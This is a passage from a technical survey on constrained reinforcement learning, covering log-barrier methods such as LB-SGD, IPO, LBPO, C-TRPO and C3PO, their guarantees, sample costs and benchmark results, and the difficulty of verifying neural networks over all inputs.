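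The minimum slack still affects how much data is needed, because the convergence proof requires the error in each slack estimate to be proportional to the square of the slack, s. The number of runs per update therefore grows as 1/s⁴. With one constraint, μ = 0.01 and σ = L = 1, the guaranteed minimum slack is about 0.0004, and the proof's constants require more than 10¹⁷ runs per update. With ten constraints, the number is around 10⁹¹. A real run may keep far more slack than this, but nobody can know that in advance.

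### What the theorem delivers, and at what cost

LB-SGD stops when the norm of its estimated gradient is at most 3μ/4. With high probability, the norm of the true gradient of the loss plus barrier is then at most μ. If we again set each constraint's multiplier to μ divided by its slack, the stopping point is an ε-KKT point with ε = μ, because each multiplier times its slack equals μ and the norm of the Lagrangian's gradient is at most μ.

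Reaching such a point takes on the order of ε⁻³ updates with ε⁻⁴ runs each, so ε⁻⁷ runs in total. At ε = 0.01 this is 10¹⁴ runs, ignoring constant factors. If each run took a minute, a single robot would need about 190 million years. For non-convex problems without constraints, the known lower bound is ε⁻⁴, or 10⁸ runs. Usmanova and colleagues attribute the extra factor of ε⁻³ to safety, though no one has shown that every safe method needs that many more runs.

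The complexity falls to about ε⁻⁶ for convex problems and about ε⁻⁴ for strongly convex ones. In both cases, the method finds a point whose loss is close to the best feasible loss, not just a KKT point.

All these figures assume that each run provides a gradient estimate. If the user can measure only values, the algorithm estimates gradients by trying random points near the current one. These points must be feasible too, so the algorithm draws them from a sphere whose radius shrinks with the slack. The usual Gaussian distribution would occasionally produce points arbitrarily far away. The number of runs needed rises by a factor of d² for d unknowns, which is 10¹² for a network with a million weights.

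### Do the assumptions hold for a neural policy?

**Training needs a known safe start**, meaning weights that give positive slack on every constraint. For a robot arm, this could be a policy that barely moves, but a network with random weights controlling a car or an aircraft is unlikely to meet this condition. If the starting weights are trained in a simulator, their safety depends on the simulator's accuracy.

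The proof assumes that the user knows the smoothness constant M, which the step rule uses, and it fails if the user's value is too low. Suppose the slack is 0.1 and the slope is zero. With M = 1, the rule allows a step of 0.316, which uses at most half the slack. If M is really 3, the same step can use 0.15, which is more than the available slack, so the next policy can break the limit.

For some policies there is a formula for M. Ni and Kamgarpour consider a policy that chooses its actions at random, where the logarithm of each action's probability has first and second derivatives of at most D₁ and D₂ with respect to the weights. If the cost per step is at most 1 and γ is the discount factor, then

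M = (D₁² + D₂) / (1 − γ)².

For a softmax policy with a separate weight for every state and action, D₁ and D₂ are both 1, so M is 20,000 at γ = 0.99. At a slack of 0.1 and a slope of 1, the longest step is 0.002 instead of 0.043. For policies where D₁ and D₂ are hard to work out, they suggest estimating the Hessian of each constraint from sampled episodes and using its size as M. This estimate measures the curvature at one set of weights, but the proof needs an upper limit over the whole feasible set. Networks with ReLU units generally have no finite M.

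**Bounded noise.** The estimates have to be correct on average, and large errors have to be about as rare as under a normal distribution with a known spread, σ. Episodes with limited length and limited cost per step meet the second condition. Ni and Kamgarpour derive σ from these limits and allow for the small bias from cutting episodes short. Estimating σ from the data instead isn't safe, because a batch of runs can easily miss a rare disaster and show no cost at all, which would make the estimated noise zero.

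Wherever one or more constraints have little slack, there must be an **escape direction** that increases the slack of all of them at a rate above l. This is the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition again, but it must now hold throughout a band along the boundary, because training may visit any part of that band.

This assumption can fail even with a single constraint, although Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in the preprint of the same paper, and Ni and Kamgarpour treat it as automatically satisfied in that case. The constraint's gradient must still be longer than l throughout the band, and the earlier constraint −x³ ≤ 0 fails this at x = 0, where its gradient is zero. A neural policy could fail in the same way if its outputs barely respond to its weights.

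With several constraints, the feasible region can also narrow to a point. The simplest form of an example from Ni and Kamgarpour is to minimise y subject to y³ + x ≥ 0 and y³ − 2x ≥ 0. The region's two edges meet at the origin, which is the solution. The barrier's minimiser is at y = 6μ and x = −54μ³, so the constraints have slacks of 162μ³ and 324μ³. At μ = 0.01, the smaller slack is about 0.00016.

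Without an escape direction, the policies remain feasible, but the guaranteed slack can shrink to the order of e^(−1/μ), and the number of episodes per update can grow as e^(4/μ). At μ = 0.1, e^(4/μ) is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

### Experiments with LB-SGD

For their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues changed the algorithm in a way that the proof doesn't cover. Noise can make an estimated slack almost zero or negative, and the barrier gradient then becomes huge or points the wrong way. The code therefore replaces any estimated slack below a small positive number with that number. If the number is 0.01, an estimated slack of −0.05 counts as 0.01, and training can continue from a policy that may already be over the limit.

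The first tests were small artificial problems in which LB-SGD received only noisy values. The main competitors were SafeOpt and LineBO, both forms of safe Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the measurements so far and tries only points that the model predicts to be safe. SafeOpt can find the global optimum, but its computation may grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. On one problem with four unknowns, SafeOpt's faster variant took 213 seconds, LineBO 41 and LB-SGD 0.8. On another with 20 unknowns, LineBO took 1,038 seconds and LB-SGD 2.7. LineBO searches along one line at a time and can get stuck near the boundary, where few lines offer a safe improvement.

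The reinforcement learning test was much larger, with a policy of about 588,400 parameters and one constraint, on expected cost. It used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal without touching obstacles, guided by images from its own point of view. Usmanova and colleagues built LB-SGD into LAMBDA, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and improves the policy on episodes generated by that model. LAMBDA normally handles constraints with an augmented Lagrangian, a primal-dual method with an added penalty.

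To start from a safe policy, they first trained the robot on an easier version of the task with a larger goal area, and confirmed that the resulting policy was still safe when the goal area shrank. They then continued training on the harder version. They did this for three kinds of robot with five random seeds each.

LB-SGD kept the cost within the limit after the switch. With the augmented Lagrangian, the cost rose quickly for all three robots because it had to learn a new multiplier for the new task. LB-SGD's final policies earned slightly less reward because staying safe limited exploration. CPO, trained separately on each version, ended above the cost limit in every case, even after 10 million steps for two of the robots and 100 million for the third.

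This is good evidence that a barrier can help when a task changes, but it doesn't test the theorem. The slack estimates came from LAMBDA's learned model, whose errors don't average out, so the assumptions about noise don't hold, as Usmanova and colleagues state. They chose a smooth activation function (ELU) to make the learned estimates of reward and cost smooth, but that doesn't make the true expected cost smooth. The safe start also applied only to the second stage, and nothing guaranteed safety while the robot learned the easier task.

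### From a KKT point to the best policy

For constrained MDPs, Ni and Kamgarpour show that LB-SGD's final policy is nearly optimal among all policies, not just a KKT point, provided the policy class is rich enough and its policies keep exploring. Their version works with ordinary episodes, whereas several competing methods need a simulator that can start from any state the user picks.

The main step is a bound on how much expected reward the current policy gives up compared with the best feasible one:

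reward gap ≤ mμ + (√τ / (1 − γ)) · (1 + Σᵢ μ/sᵢ) + (K/ω) · ‖∇B‖.

B is the expected reward plus the log barriers, K limits how fast the policy's log-probabilities change with its weights, and τ and ω describe the policy class.

Training reduces the last term, which is there because of a special property of MDPs. The difference in reward between two policies equals the advantage of the second policy's actions over the first policy's, averaged over the states that the second policy visits. So if a better policy exists, some actions must have a positive advantage under the current policy. A flexible enough policy can make these actions more likely with a small change in its weights, so the gradient can't be zero.

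The first term, mμ, is the same as in the convex theory. The best policy is feasible, so its slack on each constraint is at least zero. In the proof's linear approximation, switching to that policy therefore reduces each log barrier term by at most μ.

Two conditions on the policy class make this work:

- The number ω must be positive. It is a lower bound on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the policy's Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly changes in the weights affect the action probabilities. Gaussian policies for continuous actions satisfy this. Softmax policies, with or without a neural network, fail as they approach determinism, because their probabilities then hardly respond to the weights.
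- The transfer error τ must be small. It measures how well small changes in the weights can reproduce the advantages of all actions in the states that the best policy visits. It is zero for a softmax policy with a separate weight for every state and action, and Ni and Kamgarpour prove that it falls as neural softmax policies become richer. They don't give a value for any particular network.

Softmax policies can satisfy the first condition if the user restricts the weights to a bounded set. Every action, including dangerous ones, then keeps some minimum probability. If the best policy is deterministic, the restriction also excludes it.

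The second condition is demanding because the bound in the final theorem multiplies √τ by a factor that grows as (1 − γ)^(−2m−1). For one constraint and γ = 0.99, that expression equals a million. If the reward per step is at most 1, no policy can earn a total discounted reward above 100, so √τ has to be well below 0.0001 for the bound to be informative.

This guarantee requires about ε⁻⁶ samples, compared with ε⁻⁷ for a KKT point in the general theorem. The best comparable algorithm that only keeps the average violation over training at zero needs ε⁻⁴, so keeping every policy feasible increases the number of samples by a factor of 10,000 at ε = 0.01. The full bound also contains the factor (1 − γ)^(−10−12m), which is 10⁴⁴ for one constraint (m = 1) and γ = 0.99. The bound is useless for forecasting how many samples training will need, but it shows that the guarantee requires many more samples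 with long horizons and additional constraints.

The test was correspondingly small, with an agent moving around a 6 × 6 grid towards a goal. The grid had two forbidden areas, and the agent had four possible moves and a 10% chance of moving in a random direction. The discount factor was 0.7 and μ was 0.01. LB-SGD used 3,000 episodes per update, or 12 million over 4,000 updates. By then its slack had fallen to about 0.02, close to the optimum, which lies on the boundary, while a primal-dual method with a guarantee for its last policy still had a slack of about 0.5. A simpler log barrier method with a fixed, hand-tuned step size learned faster than LB-SGD and got closer to the best reward.

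All three methods stayed within the limits in the reported runs, but Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that estimation errors can occasionally produce an infeasible policy. Their code then returns to an earlier policy, collects more episodes and takes a smaller step. This lets training recover, but a real robot would already have run the infeasible policy.

### Safe policies can have unsafe episodes

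In both theorems, "safe" means each policy's expected cost is within the limit. In the grid test, each step in a forbidden area cost 10, and the limit on the expected discounted cost was 2. A policy meets this limit exactly if it spends the first step in a forbidden area in one episode out of five and otherwise stays out.

This is more serious because the algorithm has to run each policy many times to estimate its slack. Under the earlier limit of 0.1, the policy that causes a disaster once in a thousand runs counts as safe. With 3,000 episodes per update, as in the grid test, it would cause about three disasters before the next update. Over 1,000 updates, similar policies would cause about 3,000 disasters without violating the guarantee.

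A user can ask for a stronger guarantee by setting the cost to 1 for an unsafe episode and 0 otherwise. LB-SGD can then keep the probability of an unsafe episode below a limit for every policy it tries. But with a limit of 0.001, the slack can never exceed 0.001. Estimating the slack to within 0.0005, with the same confidence as before, takes about 25 million episodes per update according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities. If the probability of an unsafe episode is half the limit, roughly 12,500 of those episodes will be unsafe.

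## How well do barrier methods hold limits in deep reinforcement learning?

LB-SGD keeps every policy it tries feasible with high probability, but sometimes needs millions of episodes per update. The barrier methods used to train simulated robots keep the barrier, or a similarly shaped function, but drop most of the rules that LB-SGD's proof relies on, so how well they hold a limit has to be tested by experiment. In a 2026 comparison, the best-known recent barrier method had an average cost within the limit on six of nine tasks, while the original barrier method did so on only one.

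### PPO with a log barrier

Most of these methods build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm from 2017. PPO runs the current policy for some thousands of steps and estimates each action's advantage A, which is how much more reward the action led to than the policy usually gets from that state. It then adjusts the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by the old one. PPO maximises the average of

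min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip keeps r between the two bounds and ε is often 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, making it likelier still brings no further gain. This discourages large changes, for which the old policy's data would be a poor guide, but doesn't rule them out.

Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), which Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, introduced, adds a log barrier for each cost limit. With J for the policy's expected cost and d for the limit, IPO maximises

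PPO's objective + (1/t) Σᵢ log(dᵢ − Jᵢ),

so 1/t is the barrier weight μ. The paper proves that the result is within m/t of the best possible. This is the convex bound mμ again, and its proof doesn't carry over to a neural network. The bound also concerns PPO's clipped objective, which only approximates the expected reward.

*Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) states that LB-SGD's guarantee depends on its rules for step length and sampling. IPO has neither these rules nor a line search, and it keeps μ fixed during training.

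The published pseudocode also has no step for a policy that is already over the limit. A program that uses only the barrier's gradient formula would then reward the policy for raising its cost, because the constraint's multiplier becomes negative (−0.01 at t = 20 and a cost 5 above the limit). The code therefore needs an extra rule, such as replacing a negative slack with a small positive number, as LB-SGD's code does, using a relaxed barrier, or ignoring the reward and reducing the cost until there is slack again.

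This case almost certainly arose in the paper's own experiments. In one task, a simulated robot collects apples and avoids bombs. The main limit was 0.1 bombs per episode, and a randomly initialised policy hit about 0.8.

Liu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and compared IPO with CPO and a primal-dual method. On three simulated-robot tasks, with limits of 0.1, 5 and 50, IPO earned more reward than CPO at a lower constraint cost. When they raised the bomb limit to 1, IPO and CPO both earned almost as much as they would have without a limit, but CPO's cost rose to about 1 while IPO's fell to about 0.25. A barrier keeps pushing the cost down after the constraint is met, which was useful here. Liu and colleagues also found that a larger t increases both reward and cost, so they suggest a binary search for the right value. Each step of that search requires a new training run, and the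 runs with t too large will end over the limit.

### A limit for every state

Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization (LBPO), from Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, splits the limit for a whole episode into limits on single decisions. It starts from a safe policy with expected discounted cost D. In every state, the new policy may choose an action whose expected future cost is higher than that of the old policy's action, but only by

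ε = (1 − γ)(d − D).

If d = 25, D = 15 and γ = 0.99, then ε is 0.1. Even if the new policy uses this allowance at every step, the discounted total is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, exactly the slack. (The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system stays within bounds. Here the function is an upper bound on the future cost from each state.)

LBPO puts a log barrier on the unused part of the allowance. At the start of an update, the new policy equals the old one, so none of the allowance has been used and the barrier is well defined. LBPO computes the gradient at that point and takes one step, whose length depends on how much the policy's actions change. The barrier's force at that point is β/ε, where β is the barrier weight and ε is the unused allowance, so the force grows tenfold when the unused allowance shrinks to a tenth.

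However, the barrier affects only the direction of the step. The update doesn't check whether the new policy respects the allowances. It also averages the barrier over the states that the old policy visited, while the proof requires the limit to hold in every state, with exact costs.

Sikchi and colleagues tested LBPO on the 12 tasks of Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25, three seeds and 20 million steps per run. They first trained each policy on cost alone to get a safe start. Unlike most later papers, theirs reports the share of policies during training that exceeded the limit. On the eight tasks with two simple robots, LBPO's share was at most 4% on seven tasks and 34% on the eighth. CPO's share ranged from 10% to 89%, and that of PPO-Lagrangian, the standard primal-dual version of PPO, ranged from 39% to 61%. LBPO earned between 3% and 68% of the reward of unconstrained PPO on these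 tasks. On the other four tasks, which used a four-legged robot, neither LBPO nor CPO exceeded the limit, but both earned less than 2% of PPO's reward.

Sikchi and colleagues also tested a method called BACKTRACK, which maximises reward while the policy is safe and minimises cost when it isn't. This crude rule performed about as well as CPO. They conclude that CPO's near-compliance comes mostly from its recovery rule, which BACKTRACK shares, rather than from its constrained updates. Any barrier method with a recovery rule may likewise owe its compliance mostly to that rule.

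### A barrier inside the trust region

CPO is a variant of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor. TRPO looks for the best policy within a distance δ of the current one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their action probabilities. CPO also requires the predicted cost to stay within the limit, so the limit has no effect until the policy's cost is close to it.

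Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), from Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, puts the barrier into the distance. Let u be the predicted rise in cost as a fraction of the current slack. With a log barrier, the new policy has to satisfy

KL + β[−u − log(1 − u)] ≤ δ.

The bracket is zero when the cost doesn't change and tends to infinity as the update uses up the slack. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, an update can use at most about 13.5% of the slack, whereas CPO can use all of it in a single update.

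Since C-TRPO measures the distance from the current policy, its barrier moves with the policy. This barrier doesn't shift the optimum, whereas IPO's fixed barrier shifts it away from the boundary.

Milosevic and colleagues prove that training never leaves the feasible set and converges to the best feasible policy in an idealised version with infinitely small steps, exact gradients and a policy class that can represent every policy. Converging to the best feasible policy is a much stronger result than reaching a KKT point, and the proof relies on a constrained MDP being a linear program in the occupation measure.

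The practical algorithm has to estimate both the slack and the predicted rise in cost. It approximates the distance by a quadratic function, which stays finite even beyond the cost limit. C-TRPO still uses a line search, which shortens the step until the estimated distance is at most δ. In the experiments, Milosevic and colleagues also replaced the logarithm with x log x, which worked better. As the slack x tends to zero, this function stays finite, although its slope grows without bound.

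If the policy exceeds the limit anyway, the algorithm ignores the reward and minimises cost until the cost is below 80% of the limit. This adds a margin to BACKTRACK's rule, so Milosevic and colleagues tested CPO and C-TRPO with and without the margin. C-TRPO without the margin had less total violation than CPO with it, which is good evidence that the barrier itself helps.

They measured this total as cost regret, which sums the amount by which expected cost exceeded the limit across all training updates. Over eight tasks with five seeds each, C-TRPO had notably lower cost regret than the algorithms with similarly high rewards. A primal-dual version of TRPO also ended within the limit, but it oscillated around the limit during training and had much higher regret. P3O, a penalty method, had the least regret of the leading methods but earned less reward.

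### A penalty that imitates a barrier

C-TRPO's updates are expensive, and its barrier is undefined for a policy over the limit. To address both problems, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, developed C3PO, which subtracts an ordinary penalty from PPO's objective:

κ · max(0, A_c − min(b, w · b)).

Here A_c is the predicted change in cost, b is the slack (the limit minus the current cost), κ is the penalty's weight and w is a fraction, set to 0.05 in the experiments. An update can raise the predicted cost by up to 5% of the slack without penalty. If the limit is 25, that allows a rise of 0.5 when the current cost is 15, but only 0.05 when it is 24. If the current cost is 30, then b = −5, and the update is penalized unless it is predicted to remove the whole violation.

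If every update used exactly its 5%, the slack would shrink to 0.6% of its original size after 100 updates without reaching zero. C3PO thus approaches the boundary gradually, as the central path does in convex problems, but it has no barrier, and a large enough gain in reward can outweigh its finite penalty. For a large enough κ, the penalty provably gives the same solutions as the constrained update, but the proof assumes a problem that is convex in the policy, so it doesn't carry over to a network's weights. With w = 1, C3PO is identical to P3O.

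Milosevic and colleagues compared eight constrained and unconstrained methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million steps. C3PO, C-TRPO and P3O each met the limit on six tasks, PPO-Lagrangian on four and CPO on three. In a task where the robot pushes a box, C3PO earned a reward of 4.5, and no other method earned more than 1.1. But C3PO exceeded the limit on two tasks, with a mean cost of 37.9 on PointGoal, in which a robot moves to a series of goals, and 53.4 on CarButton, more than twice the limit. Milosevic and colleagues report tighter constraint enforcement than earlier PPO-based methods, which is true of their average over all tasks but not of these two.

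### Where barriers stand in 2026

The most recent large comparison is in *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), which introduces a primal-dual method called Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO). An ordinary multiplier rises slowly after a violation begins, so the policy can stay over the limit for a long time. While the policy is over the limit, CSPO adds a correction to the multiplier that is proportional to the violation divided by the squared length of the constraint's gradient. The correction is smaller where the cost changes steeply and larger where it is flat. It is zero when the constraint holds, whereas a barrier acts before the policy reaches the limit.

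The table shows returns, with costs in brackets, for five of the 12 methods. The cost limit was 25, and each method ran with five seeds and 10 million steps per task. EPO is a penalty method that learns its penalty strength.

| Task | CSPO (primal-dual) | PPO-Lagrangian (primal-dual) | EPO (penalty) | C-TRPO (barrier) | IPO (barrier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 2,755 (13.9) | 3,043 (18.0) | 3,124 (26.6) |
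| Humanoid | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 5,746 (13.1) | 5,451 (15.9) | 6,270 (30.4) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,102 (10.9) | 2,749 (15.3) | 1,826 (23.8) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,340 (12.1) | 1,597 (23.2) | 186 (27.1) |
| Swimmer | 91 (4.8) | 64 (30.5) | 42 (19.2) | 68 (16.5) | 45 (25.6) |
| CarButton | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | 0.14 (24.2) | 0.65 (34.8) | 1.13 (34.7) |
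| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 25.1 (25.2) | 23.1 (28.3) | 27.4 (27.1) |
| PointButton | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 6.4 (24.3) | 6.5 (28.9) | 7.9 (28.6) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 20.2 (24.6) | 19.3 (24.8) | 23.4 (27.5) |

C-TRPO stayed within the speed limits on all five locomotion tasks (the first five rows), usually by a comfortable margin, but it exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks. CSPO stayed within the limit on every task and earned more reward than C-TRPO on all of them except HalfCheetah. So barrier methods remain competitive with older primal-dual and penalty methods, but the best primal-dual method now outperforms them.

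IPO exceeded the limit on eight tasks. Its log barrier is undefined above the limit, so late in training it mostly relied on whatever fallback rule the code contained. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern on navigation tasks with a limit of 25, where IPO earned high returns but never reached a compliant policy. The comparison by Belouadah and colleagues may have disadvantaged IPO, because they used one barrier setting for all tasks, whereas IPO's inventors recommend a search for each task. Belouadah and colleagues also chose one of CSPO's settings separately for locomotion and navigation.

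### How to read such a table

A cost of 24 in the table is an average over episodes, so individual episodes may be far over the limit, as in the tests by Tetteh and Fleming. Belouadah and colleagues also report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so a method that fails badly in one run out of five can still appear to be within the limit.

The figures cover only the last 100 of 500 epochs, or rounds of training. Belouadah and colleagues separately count violations during training for the six primal-dual methods. CSPO averaged 123 violations on Ant, where its final cost is 24.5, and 13 on Hopper. These are far too many for a robot learning in the real world, but they may not matter in a simulator. The count doesn't include any barrier method, so it can't show whether barriers are safer during training. Cost regret and LBPO's share of unsafe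 policies are better measures of this, although they too are based on average costs.

Small differences around the limit mean little. In the C3PO comparison, C-TRPO counts as failing the box-pushing task with a cost of 25.3 ± 7.0 and as passing PointGoal with a cost of 23.3 ± 3.6.

Scores also vary between papers. PPO-Lagrangian scored 9.4 on PointGoal in the C3PO comparison and 21.8 in the CSPO comparison, although both used the same limit, number of seeds and length of training. C-TRPO scored 19.3 in both. A competing method's poor score may therefore reflect its settings or implementation more than the method itself.

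*SB-TRPO* (2025) uses a stricter standard. It sets the cost limit to zero on difficult Safety Gymnasium tasks and reports the probability of safety together with the reward. A pure log barrier can't start under this limit, because it needs a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and costs are never negative.

### Why policies break the limit

One cause is that costs are estimated from small batches. Each epoch in the CSPO comparison has 20,000 steps, or only 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If costs vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 30, the average of 20 episodes has a standard error of 6.7. A policy with a true cost of 27 would then appear within the limit of 25 almost 40% of the time, and the barrier would treat it as feasible.

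Sikchi and colleagues tested the effect of errors in cost estimates on a small problem where an agent moves around a plane for ten steps, and both reward and cost equal its distance from the start. As they used fewer samples to estimate costs, violations rose quickly for CPO and for SDDPG, which enforces the same per-state limits as LBPO but without a barrier. LBPO was more robust because its barrier leaves a margin that absorbs some of the error. Milosevic and colleagues added random noise to C-TRPO's cost estimates on the Ant task and found that more noise led to higher cost regret.

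For finite steps, the evidence is mostly theoretical. C-TRPO's idealised version never leaves the feasible set, but after a real update the cost can exceed its predicted value by up to

√(2δ) · γ · ε_c / (1 − γ),

where ε_c is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. (The barrier reduces δ here somewhat.) At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 14 times ε_c, so the bound can't rule out a violation unless the slack is large. The error arises because the prediction uses the states that the old policy visited, while the new policy may visit others.

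An infeasible start causes violations from the first episode, and sometimes training never recovers. LBPO's 34% was on PointGoal2, a task with more obstacles, where Sikchi and colleagues couldn't find a safe policy even by training on cost alone. When C-TRPO starts over the limit, it can get stuck at the boundary, where the slack is so small that the barrier blocks almost any update that would raise the cost. Its recovery rule therefore lowers the cost to 80% of the limit before training optimizes the reward again.

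## Why do many dimensions make guarantees hard?

Whether the size of neural networks explains the missing guarantees depends on what "size" means. It can mean the number of weights, inputs, outputs or constraints, and these have very different effects on barrier methods and on proofs.

A barrier method that uses only gradients can work with a huge number of weights, because the computation backpropagation needs for each gradient is roughly proportional to the number of weights. A proof about a trained network can also be possible with many weights, because they are fixed numbers by then.

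A large but finite number of constraints is also manageable. A smaller μ keeps the convex gap bound mμ small, and Dimitrieski and colleagues handled 7 million constraints. (LB-SGD is an exception, since its guaranteed slack shrinks exponentially with m.)

Having many outputs does not make a guarantee hard as long as each output has its own limit. Showing that a classifier with 200 categories gives one of them the highest score takes only 199 comparisons. Guarantees become hard when outputs become the next inputs, as in a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible 100-token answers.

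A guarantee for every input has to cover every combination of values the input variables can take, and the work this takes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. That number hardly affects the optimiser, which chooses only the weights.

### A constraint for every input

Requiring c(x, z) ≤ b for all z in Z imposes a separate constraint on the weights x for each input z, so there are infinitely many constraints if Z is an interval or a cube. A single constraint on the largest value of c(x, z) over Z can replace them, but evaluating that constraint even once requires finding the worst input, which is itself a non-convex problem.

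The usual shortcut is to impose the limits at the training points. *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020), for example, has m constraints at each of n samples. A log barrier could keep all mn of them satisfied and still permit anything in between. Suppose a network with one input has to keep its output below 1, and the training inputs are 0 and 0.1. Three ReLU units are enough to produce

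200 · [ReLU(z) − 2 ReLU(z − 0.05) + ReLU(z − 0.1)],

which is 0 at both training inputs and 10 halfway between them. Both slacks are 1, so the barrier term is −μ log 1 = 0 at each point, and nothing in the training objective reveals the spike.

Ruling out spikes requires a bound on how fast the cost changes. Let K be the Lipschitz constant, so the costs at any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between them. The limit holds throughout Z if every input in Z is within r of a checked point and every checked point has a slack of at least Kr. In the example, K is 200 and r is 0.05, so the checked points would need a slack of 10, not 1.

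Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that computing K exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every network. An upper bound on K is easier to get and also works, but a loose one demands more slack or more points. (Training can also limit K by restricting the weights.)

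The number of points is the larger problem. Ten values per input, spaced 0.1 apart, give 10⁴ grid points on the unit cube in 4 dimensions and 10¹² in 12. At a million checks per second, the first grid takes a hundredth of a second and the second takes about 12 days. Halving the spacing multiplies the work by 16 in 4 dimensions and by 4,096 in 12. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so its grid has 10³⁰⁷² points. Even if the training problem were convex, with a barrier at each of 10¹² points, μ would have to be 10⁻¹⁴ to bring the gap bound mμ down to 0.01.

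Averaging the barrier over all of Z avoids the grid but weakens the barrier. Suppose Z is the ball of radius 1 around zero in d dimensions, and the slack at input z is s + ‖z‖², which is smallest at the centre. A log barrier on that worst input alone would push s upwards with force μ/s, which grows without bound as s approaches zero. When d is above 2, the average force over the ball never exceeds μd/(d − 2), which is 3μ in three dimensions and only 1.2μ in 12. Inputs close to the worst one fill so little of the volume that a modest reduction in the loss can outweigh their effect on the average barrier, and a random batch will rarely contain one.

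*Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) presents a method for training image classifiers to resist every small change to an image. The method samples changes to find harmful ones and adjusts a multiplier on the resulting loss. The theory gives conditions under which the trained classifier probably comes close to satisfying the constraint on average over images. This may be enough for many uses, but it doesn't guarantee robustness for every input.

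### Why exact verification is hard

Verification checks, after training has fixed the weights, whether every input in one set leads to an output in another. For ReLU networks, an exact answer is possible in principle. Each unit either passes its value on unchanged (active) or outputs zero (inactive). Once we fix which units are active, the network is linear, and linear programming can find any violation or show that there is none.

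Guarantees are hard because they must cover so many cases. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of states. Most of them never occur, because the same few inputs control all the units. With d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of n units, the number of linear regions is at most of the order of n^((ℓ−1)d). For one hidden layer of 100 units, this bound is about 10⁴ with two inputs and 10²⁴ with 12. Froese and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method does essentially better than enumerating the regions, assuming a standard conjecture about how long logic puzzles take to solve.

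Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, show why the problem is NP-hard by turning such puzzles into networks. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can evaluate this clause:

1 − ReLU(c − a − b).

The result is 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 in the other seven cases. The network then adds up the results for all n clauses, and a few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The output can reach n only if some choice satisfies every clause, so a fast method for deciding whether it can reach n would also solve 3-SAT fast. Since 3-SAT is NP-hard, verification is too, and no algorithm can verify every network in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

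Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on the input that causes it, but a proof that no violation exists may be extremely long. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that proving a property for every input remains computationally hard even when no layer has more than four units. If the network's output is fed back into it for an unlimited number of rounds, the question becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it in every case.

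Allowing the weights to vary also makes verification harder. Verifying a purely linear network, the simplest kind, only requires solving a linear program when the weights are fixed. But *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that the problem becomes NP-hard if each weight may lie anywhere in a small range. Training changes the weights, so a proof about one set doesn't automatically apply to the next set the optimiser tries.

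### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Practical verifiers try to avoid most of the cases. Take a network with one input and two hidden units,

f(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), for z between −2 and 2,

and suppose we want to prove that f(z) ≤ 1.2. (The true maximum is 1.)

The simplest form of bound propagation passes intervals through the network. The first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so f is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question, because it combines the highest value of the first unit with the lowest value of the second, and no input produces both.

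Linear bounds keep track of the shared input. On this interval, the first unit never rises above the line z/2 + 1, and the second never falls below the line (z − 1)/2. Therefore

f(z) ≤ z/2 + 1 − (z − 1)/2 = 1.5.

This bound is tighter but still above 1.2, so the verifier branches on the state of the first unit. If z ≤ 0, both units are inactive and f(z) = 0. If z ≥ 0, the first unit equals z and the second is at least z − 1, so f(z) ≤ 1. Since f(z) is below 1.2 in both branches, the property holds for every input. The verifier proves this by splitting only one of the two units, without running the network on any input.

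If the claim had been f(z) ≤ 0.9, the second branch would have been unresolved, and splitting it at z = 1 would have led to the counterexample z = 1.5, where f is 1. Given enough time and exact arithmetic, branch-and-bound on a ReLU network always ends in a proof or a counterexample, though it may have to split every unit.

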